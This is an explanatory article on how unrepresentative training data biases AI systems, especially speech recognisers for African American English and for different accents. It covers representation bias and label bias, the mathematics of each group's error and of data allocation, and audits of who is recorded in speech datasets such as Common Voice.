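# Bias in AI systems from unrepresentative training data: race, language and accent

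## What unrepresentative training data is and how it can bias a system

Most AI systems in use today come from machine learning. Engineers collect examples, called training data, and have a program adjust a model until it handles them well, rather than writing out rules for recognising a face or a spoken word. When the training data leaves out or misdescribes some of the people who will later depend on the system, the system often works worse for those people or judges them more harshly. Researchers have found such differences in face recognition, medical software, speech recognition and chatbots. The cause of a particular difference is harder to establish than the difference itself, because a shortage of data is only one possible cause, and the others can remain however much more data is collected.

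### How a model learns from examples

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Each training example pairs an input, such as a recording, with a correct answer called a label, such as a written transcript. During training, a program runs the model on an input, measures how far the output is from the label, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this many times across the whole dataset. The developers keep some examples out of training as test data and try the finished model on those, because good results on the training examples are weak evidence that the model will work on new ones.

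Training usually reduces the average error over the dataset. Suppose 95 of every 100 recordings come from one group of speakers. An adjustment that slightly reduces the error on those recordings and increases it somewhat more on the other five will still lower the average, so training will tend to make it. Testing may not reveal the problem if the test data come from the same pool, because other speakers will again account for only about five in every 100 recordings, and a single overall score doesn't show their error rate separately.

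Whether a dataset is unrepresentative depends on whom the system serves. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, point out that data that represent Boston may not represent Indianapolis, and that thirty-year-old data from Boston will probably not reflect the city today. Developers who gather data through a smartphone app will reach fewer older and poorer people. Even if a sample matches the population exactly, Suresh and Guttag expect the model to be less robust for a group that makes up only 5% of it, because the model may have too few examples of that group to learn from.

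### Accent, dialect and language

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language, while a dialect also has its own grammar and vocabulary. Markl and McNulty (2022), in *Language technology practitioners as language managers*, give English as an example of a language, Scottish English as a dialect and Standard Scottish English as an accent. The border between a dialect and a language depends partly on politics and history. The distinction matters for speech systems because a recogniser built for English already has most of a Scottish English speaker's words, but almost none of a Gaelic speaker's.

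Mainstream US English is the variety that most US broadcasting uses and that speech datasets mostly contain. African American English is a dialect that many, but not all, Black Americans speak; *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) puts the number of daily speakers at over 30 million. Like every dialect, it has rules. For example, speakers may say "She happy" where Mainstream US English has "She is happy". Mojarad and Tang (2026) explain in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* that speakers drop only "is" and "are", not "was" or "were", and only where a mainstream speaker could shorten the verb, as in "she's", so they keep the verb at the end of "I know where she is". Speakers also simplify consonant clusters at the ends of words ("tes'" for "test"), as speakers of other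 kinds of English do, and they do so more often before a consonant than before a vowel.

Race and dialect overlap but are not the same, so anyone who checks a dataset has to distinguish them. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) reports that commercial recognisers had an error rate for the thirteen Black speakers from Rochester, New York, close to the rate for white Californians. The Rochester speakers used few features of African American English. A dataset can therefore be balanced by race and still contain very little of the dialect, if its Black speakers mostly speak Mainstream US English. Accent can be overlooked in a similar way. Markl and McNulty describe the hiring-software firm HireVue, which passed an outside audit that called its training data balanced by race, gender, region and job title, although bias by accent remained unstudied.

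### One call, from the recording to the mistake

An imaginary bank answers its telephone with a speech recogniser, which turns the caller's words into text. A second program uses the text to route the call. Many recognisers combine an acoustic model, which learns from recordings to match sounds to words, with a language model, which learns from text to estimate which word is likely to come next. Some newer systems do both jobs in a single network.

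Developers need recorded speech to train a speech recognition system. One classic collection is Switchboard, for which Texas Instruments recorded 2,400 telephone conversations between 543 American strangers around 1990. Markl and McNulty report that the collection under-represents African American English and that most of the speakers appear to be white, though the documentation does not give their race. Such gaps can arise without anyone intending them. For TIMIT, a collection of people reading sentences aloud, most of the speakers were Texas Instruments employees in Dallas. Large firms also train on recordings of their own customers, which leaves out everyone else. In a story that Markl and McNulty repeat, an Apple researcher asked in 2015 why African American English was not a priority for the voice assistant Siri when Singaporean English was, and a supervisor replied that "Apple products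 are for the premium market".

Such training material contains "just" with its final "t" many thousands of times, "jus'" far less often, and sentences like "my card not working" only rarely. A customer who speaks African American English might ring and say, "They just charged me twice and my card not working." The recogniser might transcribe this as, "They charged me twice and my car is not working." The routing program would then detect the word "car" and pass the call to motor insurance.

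The usual measure of such damage is the word error rate (WER). A person writes down what the caller said, a program lines up the machine's transcript against it, and the program counts the words that the machine substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). WER divides that total by the number of words spoken (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

The caller spoke ten words. The recogniser deleted "just", substituted "car" for "card" and inserted "is", so the WER is (1 + 1 + 1) / 10 = 0.3, or 30%. WER counts all three errors equally, though only "car" misdirected the call. It also depends on how the reference transcript was written. If the transcriber had changed the caller's grammar to "my card is not working", the recogniser's "is" would have counted as correct, the sentence would have had eleven words, and the WER would have been 2/11, or about 18%, for the same call and output.

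Real recognisers make errors in similar places. Mojarad and Tang ran five openly available systems, as released, on interviews with African American speakers. Word error rate was 9.7 to 13.6 percentage points higher when speakers left out "is" or "are" than when they used the verb. Simplifying a final consonant cluster mainly affected recognition of the word containing it. These results do not establish that missing training data caused the errors, because a dropped verb may also give any recogniser less information, and Mojarad and Tang did not retrain the systems to test this.

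The caller has to try again. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that such failures made African American users feel "othered", and some people change how they speak to get through. If the bank later retrains on its own calls, the data will include this caller's altered speech, or hardly any speech if the caller hung up.

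### Representation bias, learned association and label bias

The bank's caller has encountered representation bias, which arises when a group is missing from the training data, or scarce in it relative to the people the system serves. If that diagnosis is right, suitable new data should help. Suresh and Guttag use two invented engineers to show when adding data helps and when it doesn't. The first has a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's. This engineer adds photographs of women until there are as many as there are of men, and the detector improves. The second has a model that learns from human ratings of job candidates and seldom predicts that a woman is suitable. This engineer also adds many more women to the data, but the model's predictions don't change, because the new examples carry the same kind of rating as the old ones.

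A learned association is a link between a group and a trait that a model picks up from the content of its data about that group, however much data there is. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, reports that speech synthesisers tend to choose a female voice for a prompt about a nurse when the prompt names no speaker. A shortage of examples of women is unlikely to explain this. Accurate data can also produce such associations. In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, and Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should reproduce that figure. Markl and McNulty worry that hiring software trained on interviews with successful applicants could transcribe everyone equally well and still reward whatever past interviewers considered "professional" speech. Similarly, a program at the bank could get every word of the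 call right and still rate the caller a worse credit risk because of their dialect.

Label bias arises when the recorded answer a model learns to predict is a worse measure of the truth for one group than for others. The best-known case involves software that American hospitals and insurers use to choose patients with complex needs for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores that one widely used commercial algorithm had given to 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, together with their health records and insurance claims. The algorithm used data from the previous year's claims, including diagnoses, medications, costs, age and sex, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for its programme. At that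 score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify.

The fault lay in the label, because the programme was for people with great medical needs but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of each patient's care. It predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients' care went on to cost $5,147 and white patients' care $4,995. Yet for the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to earlier research on poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients, all of which can keep sick people from getting care and so lower their costs. An algorithm that predicts cost accurately will therefore understate how ill Black patients are.

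More data from the same source would not have fixed this, because another million claims from Black patients would have shown the same low costs and made the algorithm predict them more precisely. Changing the label did help. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's own data, again without race. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The second model was somewhat worse at predicting spending. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% for the cost model. Doctors had the final say on enrolment but had corrected only a small part of the imbalance.

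A single system can have several of these problems at once, and one can lead to another. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that representation bias can create spurious correlations between a group and another characteristic. If a bank's only recordings of a dialect came from its debt-collection line, a model trained on them might link the dialect with debt.

### Errors in yes-or-no decisions

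WER suits transcripts, but other systems answer yes or no and can be wrong in two ways. Suppose the bank also checks its callers' identity by voice. A program scores how similar the caller's voice is to a stored sample and reports a match if the score is above a set threshold. A false positive would let an impostor in, while a false negative would lock out the account's owner. The false positive rate is the share of cases where the system answers "yes" out of all those where the true answer is "no". The false negative rate is the share where it answers "no" out of all those where the true answer is "yes". If 1,000 genuine customers ring and the system rejects 30, its false negative rate is 3%.

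Lowering the threshold produces more matches, both true and false, so the bank locks out fewer genuine customers but lets in more impostors. The same threshold may produce different error rates for different groups. If the model separates voices poorly in a dialect that was rare in its training data, two strangers who speak that dialect may get a high similarity score, which raises the false positive rate for that group.

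A police face search compares a photograph with a database of faces to identify the person shown. If that person is not in the database, any candidate match the search returns is the wrong person. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a candidate. If four out of 1,000 such searches return one, the FPIR is 0.4%.

The performance gap is the difference between two groups' results on the same task, using any of these measures. A recogniser with a WER of 30% for one group of callers and 15% for another has a gap of 15 percentage points. The same gap could result from scarce recordings, a bad label or poor telephone lines.

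### What each kind of evidence can show about cause

Mathematical proofs can show how a shortage of examples must affect a system under stated assumptions, but real voices and faces may not satisfy those assumptions. Counting who appears in datasets shows which groups are missing, but not whether their absence harmed anyone. Training experiments provide the strongest evidence of cause, because researchers can train the same model on different mixes of data and keep everything else fixed. Their results do not always fit the missing-data explanation. Mojarad and Tang cite work on Irish in which a speech recogniser still performed unequally across dialects after training on a balanced mix of them.

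Tests of finished systems measure the gap in products that people use, but developers seldom disclose their training data, so outsiders have to infer the cause. Koenecke and colleagues could only name too little audio from Black speakers as the "likely cause" of the gap they measured. A matched-guise test, which presents the same content in different accents, voices or dialects and compares the system's judgements, at least rules out the content as an explanation, but it is hard to do cleanly with speech. Lin and colleagues warn that voice-conversion software changes more than the trait being tested and leaves traces in the sound that a model may be reacting to. Comparisons over time help a little. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) found that the gap between Mainstream US English and minority accents was not reliably shrinking in systems released between 2021 and 2025, when training sets grew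 enormously. This is evidence against the idea that more data of any kind will close the gap, but it doesn't show what adding more of the missing data would do.

Complaints, court files and call logs record what happened to particular people, which laboratory tests cannot do. They are the weakest evidence of what caused a problem, because they rarely show how many people the system served correctly and almost never identify the data used to train it.

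## Why a group with little data gets more errors: the mathematics

The average error that training reduces counts each group in proportion to its allocation, the share of the training set that comes from it. For two groups, A and B:

average training error = α_A · R_A + α_B · R_B

Here α is a group's allocation and R is its error. Suppose group A supplies 5% of the data and group B supplies the other 95%. An adjustment that lowers group B's error by one percentage point then lowers the average error as long as it raises group A's error by less than 19 points, because 95 / 5 = 19.

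In *Representation Matters* (2021), Rolf, Worledge and colleagues write the error over a whole population as the same kind of sum, with each group's population share, γ, in place of its allocation. Suppose a model is wrong for 2% of group B and 30% of group A, and A makes up 5% of the population. The overall error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%. The developer can then correctly report an accuracy of 96.6%, even though the model's accuracy for group A is only 70%.

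A group's small weight in the average training error harms it only if the model has to trade accuracy on that group against accuracy on another. Consider a model that must predict the same number for everyone, when the right answer is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. If training minimises the squared error and A supplies 5% of the data, the model predicts 0.05. The squared error is then about 0.90 for group A and 0.0025 for group B, and adding a million examples in the same proportions would not change this. With equal numbers from each group, the model would predict 0.5 and have a squared error of 0.25 for both. A model with an input that distinguishes the groups could get both right whatever the mix, but only if it had enough examples of group A to learn the difference. A small group can therefore do badly because its errors carry little weight in training or because it supplies too few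 examples to learn from, and these two problems need different remedies.

### Noise, bias and variance

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's expected error into noise, bias and variance. If we drew many training sets of the same size from the same population and trained the same kind of model on each, the models would disagree about some inputs because they had learned from different examples. Variance is the error that comes from this disagreement. Bias, in the statistical sense, is the error that comes from the difference between the models' typical prediction and the best possible prediction from the same inputs. Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible prediction, because the inputs don't fully determine the answer.

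The imaginary bank's speech recogniser would have high variance for a dialect with only forty recordings, since training on a different forty might have produced a different model. It would have high statistical bias if it relied on a fixed list of pronunciations that suited one dialect better than another. Noise would be high for callers whose telephone lines cut out.

The performance gap between two groups is then:

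gap = |(N_A − N_B) + (B_A − B_B) + (V_A − V_B)|

The differences can have opposite signs, so two large ones may cancel and leave a small gap. For yes-or-no decisions, Chen and colleagues also have to adjust the weights on noise and variance. For instance, where the models' usual answer is wrong, variance reduces the error because a model that gives varying answers will sometimes be right by chance.

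Training on more examples from a group reduces the variance in the model's predictions for that group. Reducing statistical bias requires a more flexible or better-suited model. Noise falls only if someone measures something new, such as a laboratory result missing from the medical notes. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between two groups, no model using the existing inputs can close the gap in error without predicting less accurately than the best possible model.

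It is hard to tell how much noise, statistical bias and variance each contribute to the error. Researchers can estimate variance by retraining the model on resampled data. But noise and statistical bias are both defined relative to the best possible prediction, which experimenters typically don't have, as *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) points out.

Chen and colleagues tested their approach on three datasets and reached a different diagnosis for each. The first contained 13,244 book reviews, 18% of them about books by women, and the task was to predict the star rating from the text. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had a mean squared error of 0.358 for women's books and 0.224 for men's. Curves fitted to the errors at increasing training-set sizes levelled off at nearly the same value for both groups, which suggests little difference in noise. Chen and colleagues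 then held the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and added reviews of women's books until the numbers were equal. A linear model's error for women's books fell far below its error for men's. The original gap therefore seems to be mostly representation bias, caused by having too few reviews of women's books.

The second dataset came from the US census, and the task was to predict whether each of 32,561 people earned more than $50,000. The model missed 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in false negative rates by 40%. Chen and colleagues projected that, with unlimited data, a gap of about four percentage points would remain in false negative rates and about eight points in false positive rates. Men, who made up two-thirds of the dataset, had the higher false positive rate, as well as higher overall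 error and higher estimated noise.

In the third case, a model used notes on 25,879 intensive-care patients in Boston to predict who would die in hospital. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up about 3% of the dataset and White patients made up 71%. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across five ethnic groups, and a larger training set did not reliably reduce them. Chen and colleagues recommended collecting laboratory results and fuller medical histories instead.

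### A scaling law for each group's error

The curves that Chen and colleagues fitted relate a group's error to the number of its own examples. Rolf and colleagues added a term for everybody's data together:

r = σ² · n_g^(−p) + τ² · n^(−q) + δ

In this scaling law, r is the expected error for group g, n_g is the number of training examples from that group, and n is the number from all groups. The first term is the error that only the group's own examples can reduce. Its size depends on σ², and p determines how fast it shrinks as n_g grows. At p = 1, doubling the group's examples halves the term, while at p = 0.5, halving it takes four times as many examples. The second term is the error that examples from any group can reduce, and τ² and q play the same roles in it as σ² and p do in the first. The last term, δ, is the error that remains even with unlimited data, including noise and any statistical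 bias that more data cannot remove.

The two data terms arise in a simple regression where an outcome depends on the same features in the same way for two groups, but one group has a higher baseline. Examples from both groups help to estimate the effect of the features, but only a group's own examples help to estimate its baseline. Rolf and colleagues calculate that one part of the error is then proportional to 1/n_g and another shrinks roughly as 1/n. If a developer trains a separate model for each group, τ is zero. If group membership is irrelevant to the prediction and the model reflects this, σ is zero, and a group's share of the data makes no difference.

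For a worked example, let σ² = 1, p = 0.5 and τ = δ = 0 for both groups. The training set has 10,000 examples, and the minority is 5% of the population. If the data mirror the population, the minority supplies 500 examples and the majority 9,500:

minority error = 1 / √500 ≈ 0.045

majority error = 1 / √9,500 ≈ 0.010

average error = 0.05 × 0.0447 + 0.95 × 0.0103 ≈ 0.0120

Both groups are designed to be equally hard to learn, yet the minority's error rate is more than four times the majority's. The average error rate is close to the majority's, so it barely reflects this gap.

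If the proportions stay the same, the ratio between the two errors is √19, or about 4.4, for a dataset of any size. A hundred times as much data would divide both errors by ten, so the gap would shrink from 3.4 percentage points to 0.34. On these assumptions, larger training sets should narrow gaps even if their composition does not improve. *Connecting the Dots* did not reliably find such narrowing in speech recognisers between 2021 and 2025. Perhaps recordings of minority accents did not grow in proportion to the rest, or p is very small for speech, or much of the gap comes from δ.

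### The best share of the data for a small group

A developer who can afford n examples may be able to choose how many come from each group. The split affects neither the second term nor δ, so lowering the average error means minimising the sum of γ_g · σ² · n_g^(−p) over the groups. At the best split, swapping an example from one group for an example from the other cannot help, so one more example must lower the average by the same amount in either group. Differentiating gives that amount as p · γ_g · σ² · n_g^(−(1+p)). With the same σ² and p for both groups, the condition becomes:

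γ_A · n_A^(−(1+p)) = γ_B · n_B^(−(1+p))

n_A / n_B = (γ_A / γ_B)^(1/(1+p))

The best allocation is therefore proportional to γ^(1/(1+p)). The exponent is less than 1, which pulls unequal shares closer together, so the smaller of two groups should get more than its population share. In the example, the exponent is 2/3, which gives 0.05^(2/3) ≈ 0.136 and 0.95^(2/3) ≈ 0.966. The minority should therefore supply 0.136 / (0.136 + 0.966), or about 12% of the data.

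| Minority's allocation | Minority error | Majority error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (its population share) | 0.0447 | 0.0103 | 0.0120 |
| 12.3% (lowest average) | 0.0285 | 0.0107 | 0.0116 |
| 50% (equal numbers) | 0.0141 | 0.0141 | 0.0141 |

Raising the minority's share of the training data from 5% to 12.3% lowers the average error by 3%. It cuts the minority's error by more than a third and raises the majority's by about 4%. Using equal numbers from each group would remove the gap but make the average error 18% higher than at population shares. A developer who cares only about average accuracy would therefore still benefit from over-sampling the minority, though not to the point of equality.

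If σ² differs between the groups, each group's best share becomes proportional to (γσ²)^(1/(1+p)). If σ² were four times as large for the minority as for the majority, the minority's best share would rise to about 26%.

Each group's exact share of the training data may not matter much for average accuracy. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a different mathematical model, with four groups and a test that counted each group equally, and computed the accuracy for 117,649 mixes of training data. A perfectly balanced mix scored 0.921, and a tenth of the mixes scored at least 0.918, including some that were far from balanced.

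Over-sampling the minority is not always right, even in theory. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, analyse two groups that must share one linear model. When the developer already knows how each group's features vary, their rule assigns examples in proportion to the weight on a group's errors, the noise in its outcomes and a measure of how widely its features vary. The statistician Jerzy Neyman published a similar rule for surveys in 1934. If the weights are population shares and the groups are otherwise alike, the minority in the example should get exactly 5% of the data. When the developer doesn't know how the features vary and the groups need very different models, the best split moves towards equal numbers.

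Fallah and colleagues also show that if the features vary in the same way in both groups, limited data add the same expected error to each, even if one group supplied far fewer examples. This is because both groups use the same model, so mistakes in estimating it affect them equally. A group with fewer examples gets more error from limited data only if the model has to learn something particular to that group, such as the grammar of a dialect.

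### How well the law fits real datasets

Rolf and colleagues tested the law on photographs of animals and vehicles, skin lesions from older and younger patients, reviews of history and fantasy books, online students with less and more schooling, and women and men in US census data. They did not group any of the data by race, accent or dialect. For each dataset, they trained models on 124 combinations of group sizes, ten times each, and fitted the law to the resulting errors.

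The fitted curves followed the overall trends only when Rolf and colleagues let p and q differ between groups, although the formula for the best allocation assumes they are the same. For the photographs, p was about 0.5, so doubling a group's examples would cut its first term by roughly 30%. For skin lesions, p was 0.20 in older patients and 0.13 in younger ones, so doubling would cut the term by 13% and 9%. For fantasy reviews, p was 0.02, and doubling would cut the term by about 1%. The worked example's p = 0.5 is therefore a favourable case for collecting more data from a small group. In the book, student and census data, the term for total data also had more influence than the first term.

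Many of the estimates were too uncertain to use. The estimated error floor for fantasy reviews was practically zero, with a standard deviation of 0.72, so the fit could not show whether more data would eventually remove the errors. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, had more trouble when they fitted the same law to a model that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. With patients grouped by sex, one coefficient was about 3,137, with a standard deviation of 13,746. They attribute this to groups that gained nothing from more of their own data and so gave no curve to fit. They link how much a group's performance depends on its share of the training data to how far apart the groups already are in the model's internal representation.

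Rolf and colleagues also tried using the law to plan data collection. They took a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each genre, fitted the law, and calculated the mix that should give the worse-off genre the lowest error. On average, models trained on new samples with that mix did better for the worse-off genre than models trained on equal numbers or population shares, and the overall error did not rise. But the recommended mix depended heavily on the pilot. For a new sample of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share of history reviews ranged from almost zero to 82% across ten pilots, while the best share in hindsight was 7%.

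*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test for languages, with 774 training experiments on language models. For multilingual models, a law that counted only text in the target language explained 70% of the variation in error. Adding a term for text in all other languages raised this to 98%. Predicting the results of new language mixes also required knowing which other languages were present. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another, while Urdu and Pashto fared worse alongside every other language considered. The experiments also showed that adding languages to a model of fixed size raised its error on each, which is a version of the compromise in the one-number model. The increase was smaller in larger models.

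### Reweighting and better allocation

Developers who cannot collect more data can count each minority example several times, which is called importance weighting, or use worst-group training, which concentrates on whichever group has the highest error. In the one-number model, counting each of group A's examples 19 times would move the answer to 0.5, as equal numbers of examples would, because the only problem there is the groups' unequal weight. When the problem is scarcity, reweighting is a poorer substitute for more data, because counting 500 recordings 19 times adds no new speakers and magnifies the peculiarities of the existing ones.

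Rolf and colleagues prove a version of this. Unless the weights match how variable the errors are in each group, some other allocation, with other weights, will estimate the same target with less random variation. In their experiments, importance weighting and worst-group training helped most when one group had almost no data, and the advantage shrank as the allocation improved. Neither method helped as much as a well-chosen allocation did. Worst-group training did better than importance weighting on the two image datasets. On the other three datasets, they tried only importance weighting, which made little difference for the student and census data and made predictions of book ratings worse.

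### Where the assumptions fail

The law measures error against the recorded labels. The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined predicted cost well for both Black and white patients, so its error by this measure was low for both groups. The law has no term for the difference between a patient's costs and illness. Rolf and colleagues give the same warning about allocation. If labelers systematically misrepresent a group, the mix of training data that best predicts their labels is not a desirable one.

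The law also assumes that each example is drawn independently from the group. A set of 500 recordings of 10 speakers contains less information than 500 recordings of 500 speakers, although n_g is the same. The count can also mislead if it covers the wrong group, such as speakers of a given race when the model has to learn a dialect.

The worked example also makes the simplifying assumption that both groups are equally hard to predict. Suppose instead that the minority has an error floor of δ = 0.03 and the majority has none. The best allocation still gives the minority 12.3% of the data, because the split doesn't affect δ, but the errors are now 0.058 for the minority and 0.011 for the majority. To make them equal, the developer would have to take 94% of the data from the minority, which is 5% of the population. Both errors would then be about 0.040, and the average error would be three times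 as high as under the best allocation. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) shows more generally that when one group is intrinsically harder to predict, near-equal performance forces the overall error up to a level that depends on the harder group's best achievable error.

Differences in difficulty between groups seem to be common. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) used US census data to predict the income of full-time workers in every state. It split the workers into two groups and compared how much the best model for each group could improve on a baseline. The ratio of the two improvements would be 1 if both groups had equal room for improvement. Over 400 combinations of state, grouping and input, the ratio ranged from 0.04 to 3.48.

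Extra data can make a model worse, although the second term of the law implies that data from any source will help or at least do no harm. Rolf and colleagues found an example in their skin images, where one study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images and all 7,401 were benign. When they left that study out, the model got better at ranking malignant lesions above benign ones in the other studies, improving from 0.890 to 0.905 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) reports mixed results from adding data from three other hospitals. At one hospital the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 33 percentage points to 5, while at another it rose from 20 to 45, probably because the samples were small.

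Finally, the law does not apply to a group that is missing from the training data, because the first term becomes infinite when n_g = 0. Rolf and colleagues also fitted the law only above a minimum of 50 to 2,500 examples per group, depending on the dataset. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) tested this case by removing the disadvantaged group from the training data. In most of the datasets a standard measure of the gap barely changed, and in two it narrowed slightly. If removing a group's examples leaves the gap unchanged, a shortage of those examples cannot explain it. The result is closer to the case where σ is near zero, in which the remaining group's data provide nearly everything the model can learn about both groups.

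## Who is in the datasets

To apply the scaling law to a dialect, a developer needs to know n_g, the number of training examples from its speakers. Researchers have tried to provide such numbers by counting who appears in public datasets. The most detailed figures come from Common Voice, Mozilla's speech collection. Volunteers read sentences aloud on a website, and other volunteers vote on whether each recording matches the text. Speakers can choose to state their accent, age and gender.

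### Accents in Common Voice

The English collection in Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) contains 2.57 million clips, or 3,766 hours, from 99,724 speakers. These are the figures for some of its accents:

| Accent | Share of clips | Speakers | Clips per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.2% | 10,918 | 52 |
| England | 7.9% | 3,419 | 59 |
| India and South Asia | 5.9% | 3,011 | 51 |
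| Scotland | 2.6% | 267 | 255 |
| Southern Africa | 2.3% | 429 | 140 |
| Singapore | 0.2% | 110 | 43 |
| West Indies and Bermuda | under 0.1% | 74 | 16 |

The accents on Mozilla's list, including "other", add up to about 58% of the clips. The remaining 42% have no accent label, so US English could make up anywhere from 22% to 65% of the collection. *Mind the data gap(s)* (Markl, 2022) found that 51% of the recordings in the 2021 release had no accent label.

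An accent's share of clips can be very different from its share of speakers. Scottish English has almost as many clips as Australian English, but the Scottish clips come from 267 people and the Australian clips from 941. In the Spanish collection, Mozilla Common Voice lists a Mexican accent for 52.4% of clips but only 5.1% of speakers. A developer who counted clips would overestimate how many different Mexican or Scottish voices a model could learn from.

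The categories are also broad. One label covers India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, and there is none for African American English, whose speakers presumably appear under "United States English" or have no label. Since 2022 volunteers have been able to describe their accents in their own words. *Common Voice and Accent Choice* (Reid and Williams, 2023) analysed 14,822 accent entries and, after merging duplicates, found 164 distinct descriptions, of which only 16 came from Mozilla's menu. One person wrote "Indian with a tinge of an RP accent" (Received Pronunciation, a prestigious British accent). Such descriptions are more informative than a country name, but each is too rare to form a group for testing. For example, only 17 speakers called their accent Midwestern.

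Common Voice captures accents much better than dialects because speakers read sentences aloud instead of choosing their own words. Wikipedia supplied 92.9% of the English sentences, so a volunteer who would say "my card not working" on the phone usually reads standard written English instead. Markl suggests that Mozilla chose read sentences because they don't need expensive transcription. Mozilla also collects unscripted speech, but the English part of *Common Voice Spontaneous Speech 3.0* (2026) has only 18 hours from 596 speakers, about half a percent of the read collection.

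### More hours and more languages

A larger dataset may not contain more accents, because the added recordings may come from similar speakers or be in other languages. VoxPopuli, a set of recordings from the European Parliament, has about 400,000 hours of speech. About 1,800 hours have transcripts, and according to *Connecting the Dots*, 29 hours are of English in 15 European accents. Mozilla added about 598 hours of read speech to Common Voice in one release, and the fastest-growing languages in Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live* included Pashto, Georgian and Afaan Oromo. That growth helps people who speak those languages, but not a Jamaican customer speaking English to a bank's speech recognition system.

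Developers of multilingual datasets often treat each language as if everyone spoke it the same way. Google's FLEURS, for example, covers 101 languages. Its creators took sentences from English Wikipedia, had professionals translate them, and recorded three native speakers reading each one. *Connecting the Dots* describes the English recordings as Mainstream US English, so FLEURS adds a hundred other languages to a training set but no other accent of English.

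Language labels in speech datasets can be wrong. For *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets*, Lau, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran automatic checks on Common Voice, FLEURS and VoxPopuli and asked native speakers of around 40 languages to review random samples. In FLEURS, 98.6% of the sentences under the code for Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in education and religion, and none were wholly in dialect. About 90% of the sentences under the code for Hong Kong Cantonese were in a written standard based on Mandarin, and none were in Cantonese. Lau and colleagues suspect that the coding system contributed to the Arabic error, because it pairs a language with a country and Modern Standard Arabic belongs to no single country.

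One person recorded all of the Zulu in Common Voice 17.0, and the Northern Sotho and Haitian Creole recordings also came from one person each. The Taiwanese Southern Min collection had 21 hours of audio but only about 10 hours of speech, because many of the prompts were single words and the rest of the audio was largely silence.

*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) traced the origins of 3,916 public datasets released between 1990 and 2024, covering 608 languages. It measured how evenly the data were spread using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every language has the same amount of data and 1 if a single language has all of it. The number of languages rose steadily, but the coefficients stayed above 0.7 and, except for the spread of text across language families, had not improved significantly since 2013. Large multilingual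 projects reduced the concentration for a time, but most of the datasets that followed covered one language.

Longpre and colleagues also found that organisations in North America and Europe created 93% of the text and 61% of the hours of speech in the datasets, while those in Africa and South America created less than 0.2% of each. These figures show who assembled the data but not who speaks in it. For instance, most of the 39% of speech hours attributed to Asian organisations came from one collection, YODAS.

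### How the skew arises

People who volunteer recordings for an open dataset are not a random sample of speakers. Common Voice is open to everyone, but among clips with a stated gender, men recorded more than twice as many as women. Markl points to unequal access to devices, skills and free time, which favours younger and richer people. Ideas about what counts as "good" English may also put off speakers of less prestigious varieties, and some people may not want their voices in such a dataset. These explanations are plausible, but Markl did not survey people who did not contribute.

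When researchers recruit speakers themselves, they often start with people who are easy to reach. Speakers for Switchboard-2, a successor to the Switchboard telephone collection, came mainly through universities and personal networks in the late 1990s. Most were students, with an average age of about 24, and nearly all appear to have been native speakers of US English, but their race was not recorded. Markl adds that speech researchers routinely exclude second-language speakers and people with speech or hearing impairments.

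Careful recruitment can correct one imbalance in a dataset while leaving others. The Indian project behind *VAANI* (2026) recorded 158,441 people, 53% of them women, but 61% were in their twenties and only 0.15% were over 70. *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me* (2026) describes a set of Spanish voice commands labelled for 14 accents, including Chilean and Philippine, but speakers from central southern Spain dominate the training data.

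Recording people is expensive, so developers increasingly use existing recordings. In *Sound Check* (2025), Agnew, Barnett and colleagues identified 175 audio datasets in research papers from May 2023 to May 2024. Of the 77 speech datasets whose languages they examined, 50 were entirely in English. Of the 59 speech papers, 35 used recordings from LibriVox or datasets derived from it. LibriVox volunteers read out-of-copyright books aloud, so a model trained on their recordings learns mostly from people reading century-old prose. YouTube is now the largest source, and supplied 69% of the speech and 71% of the video in the audit by Longpre and colleagues. Before 2018, the main sources of speech were telephone calls, audiobooks and recruited speakers. Nobody selects the speakers on YouTube, so the mix depends on who posts videos and which videos developers can use.

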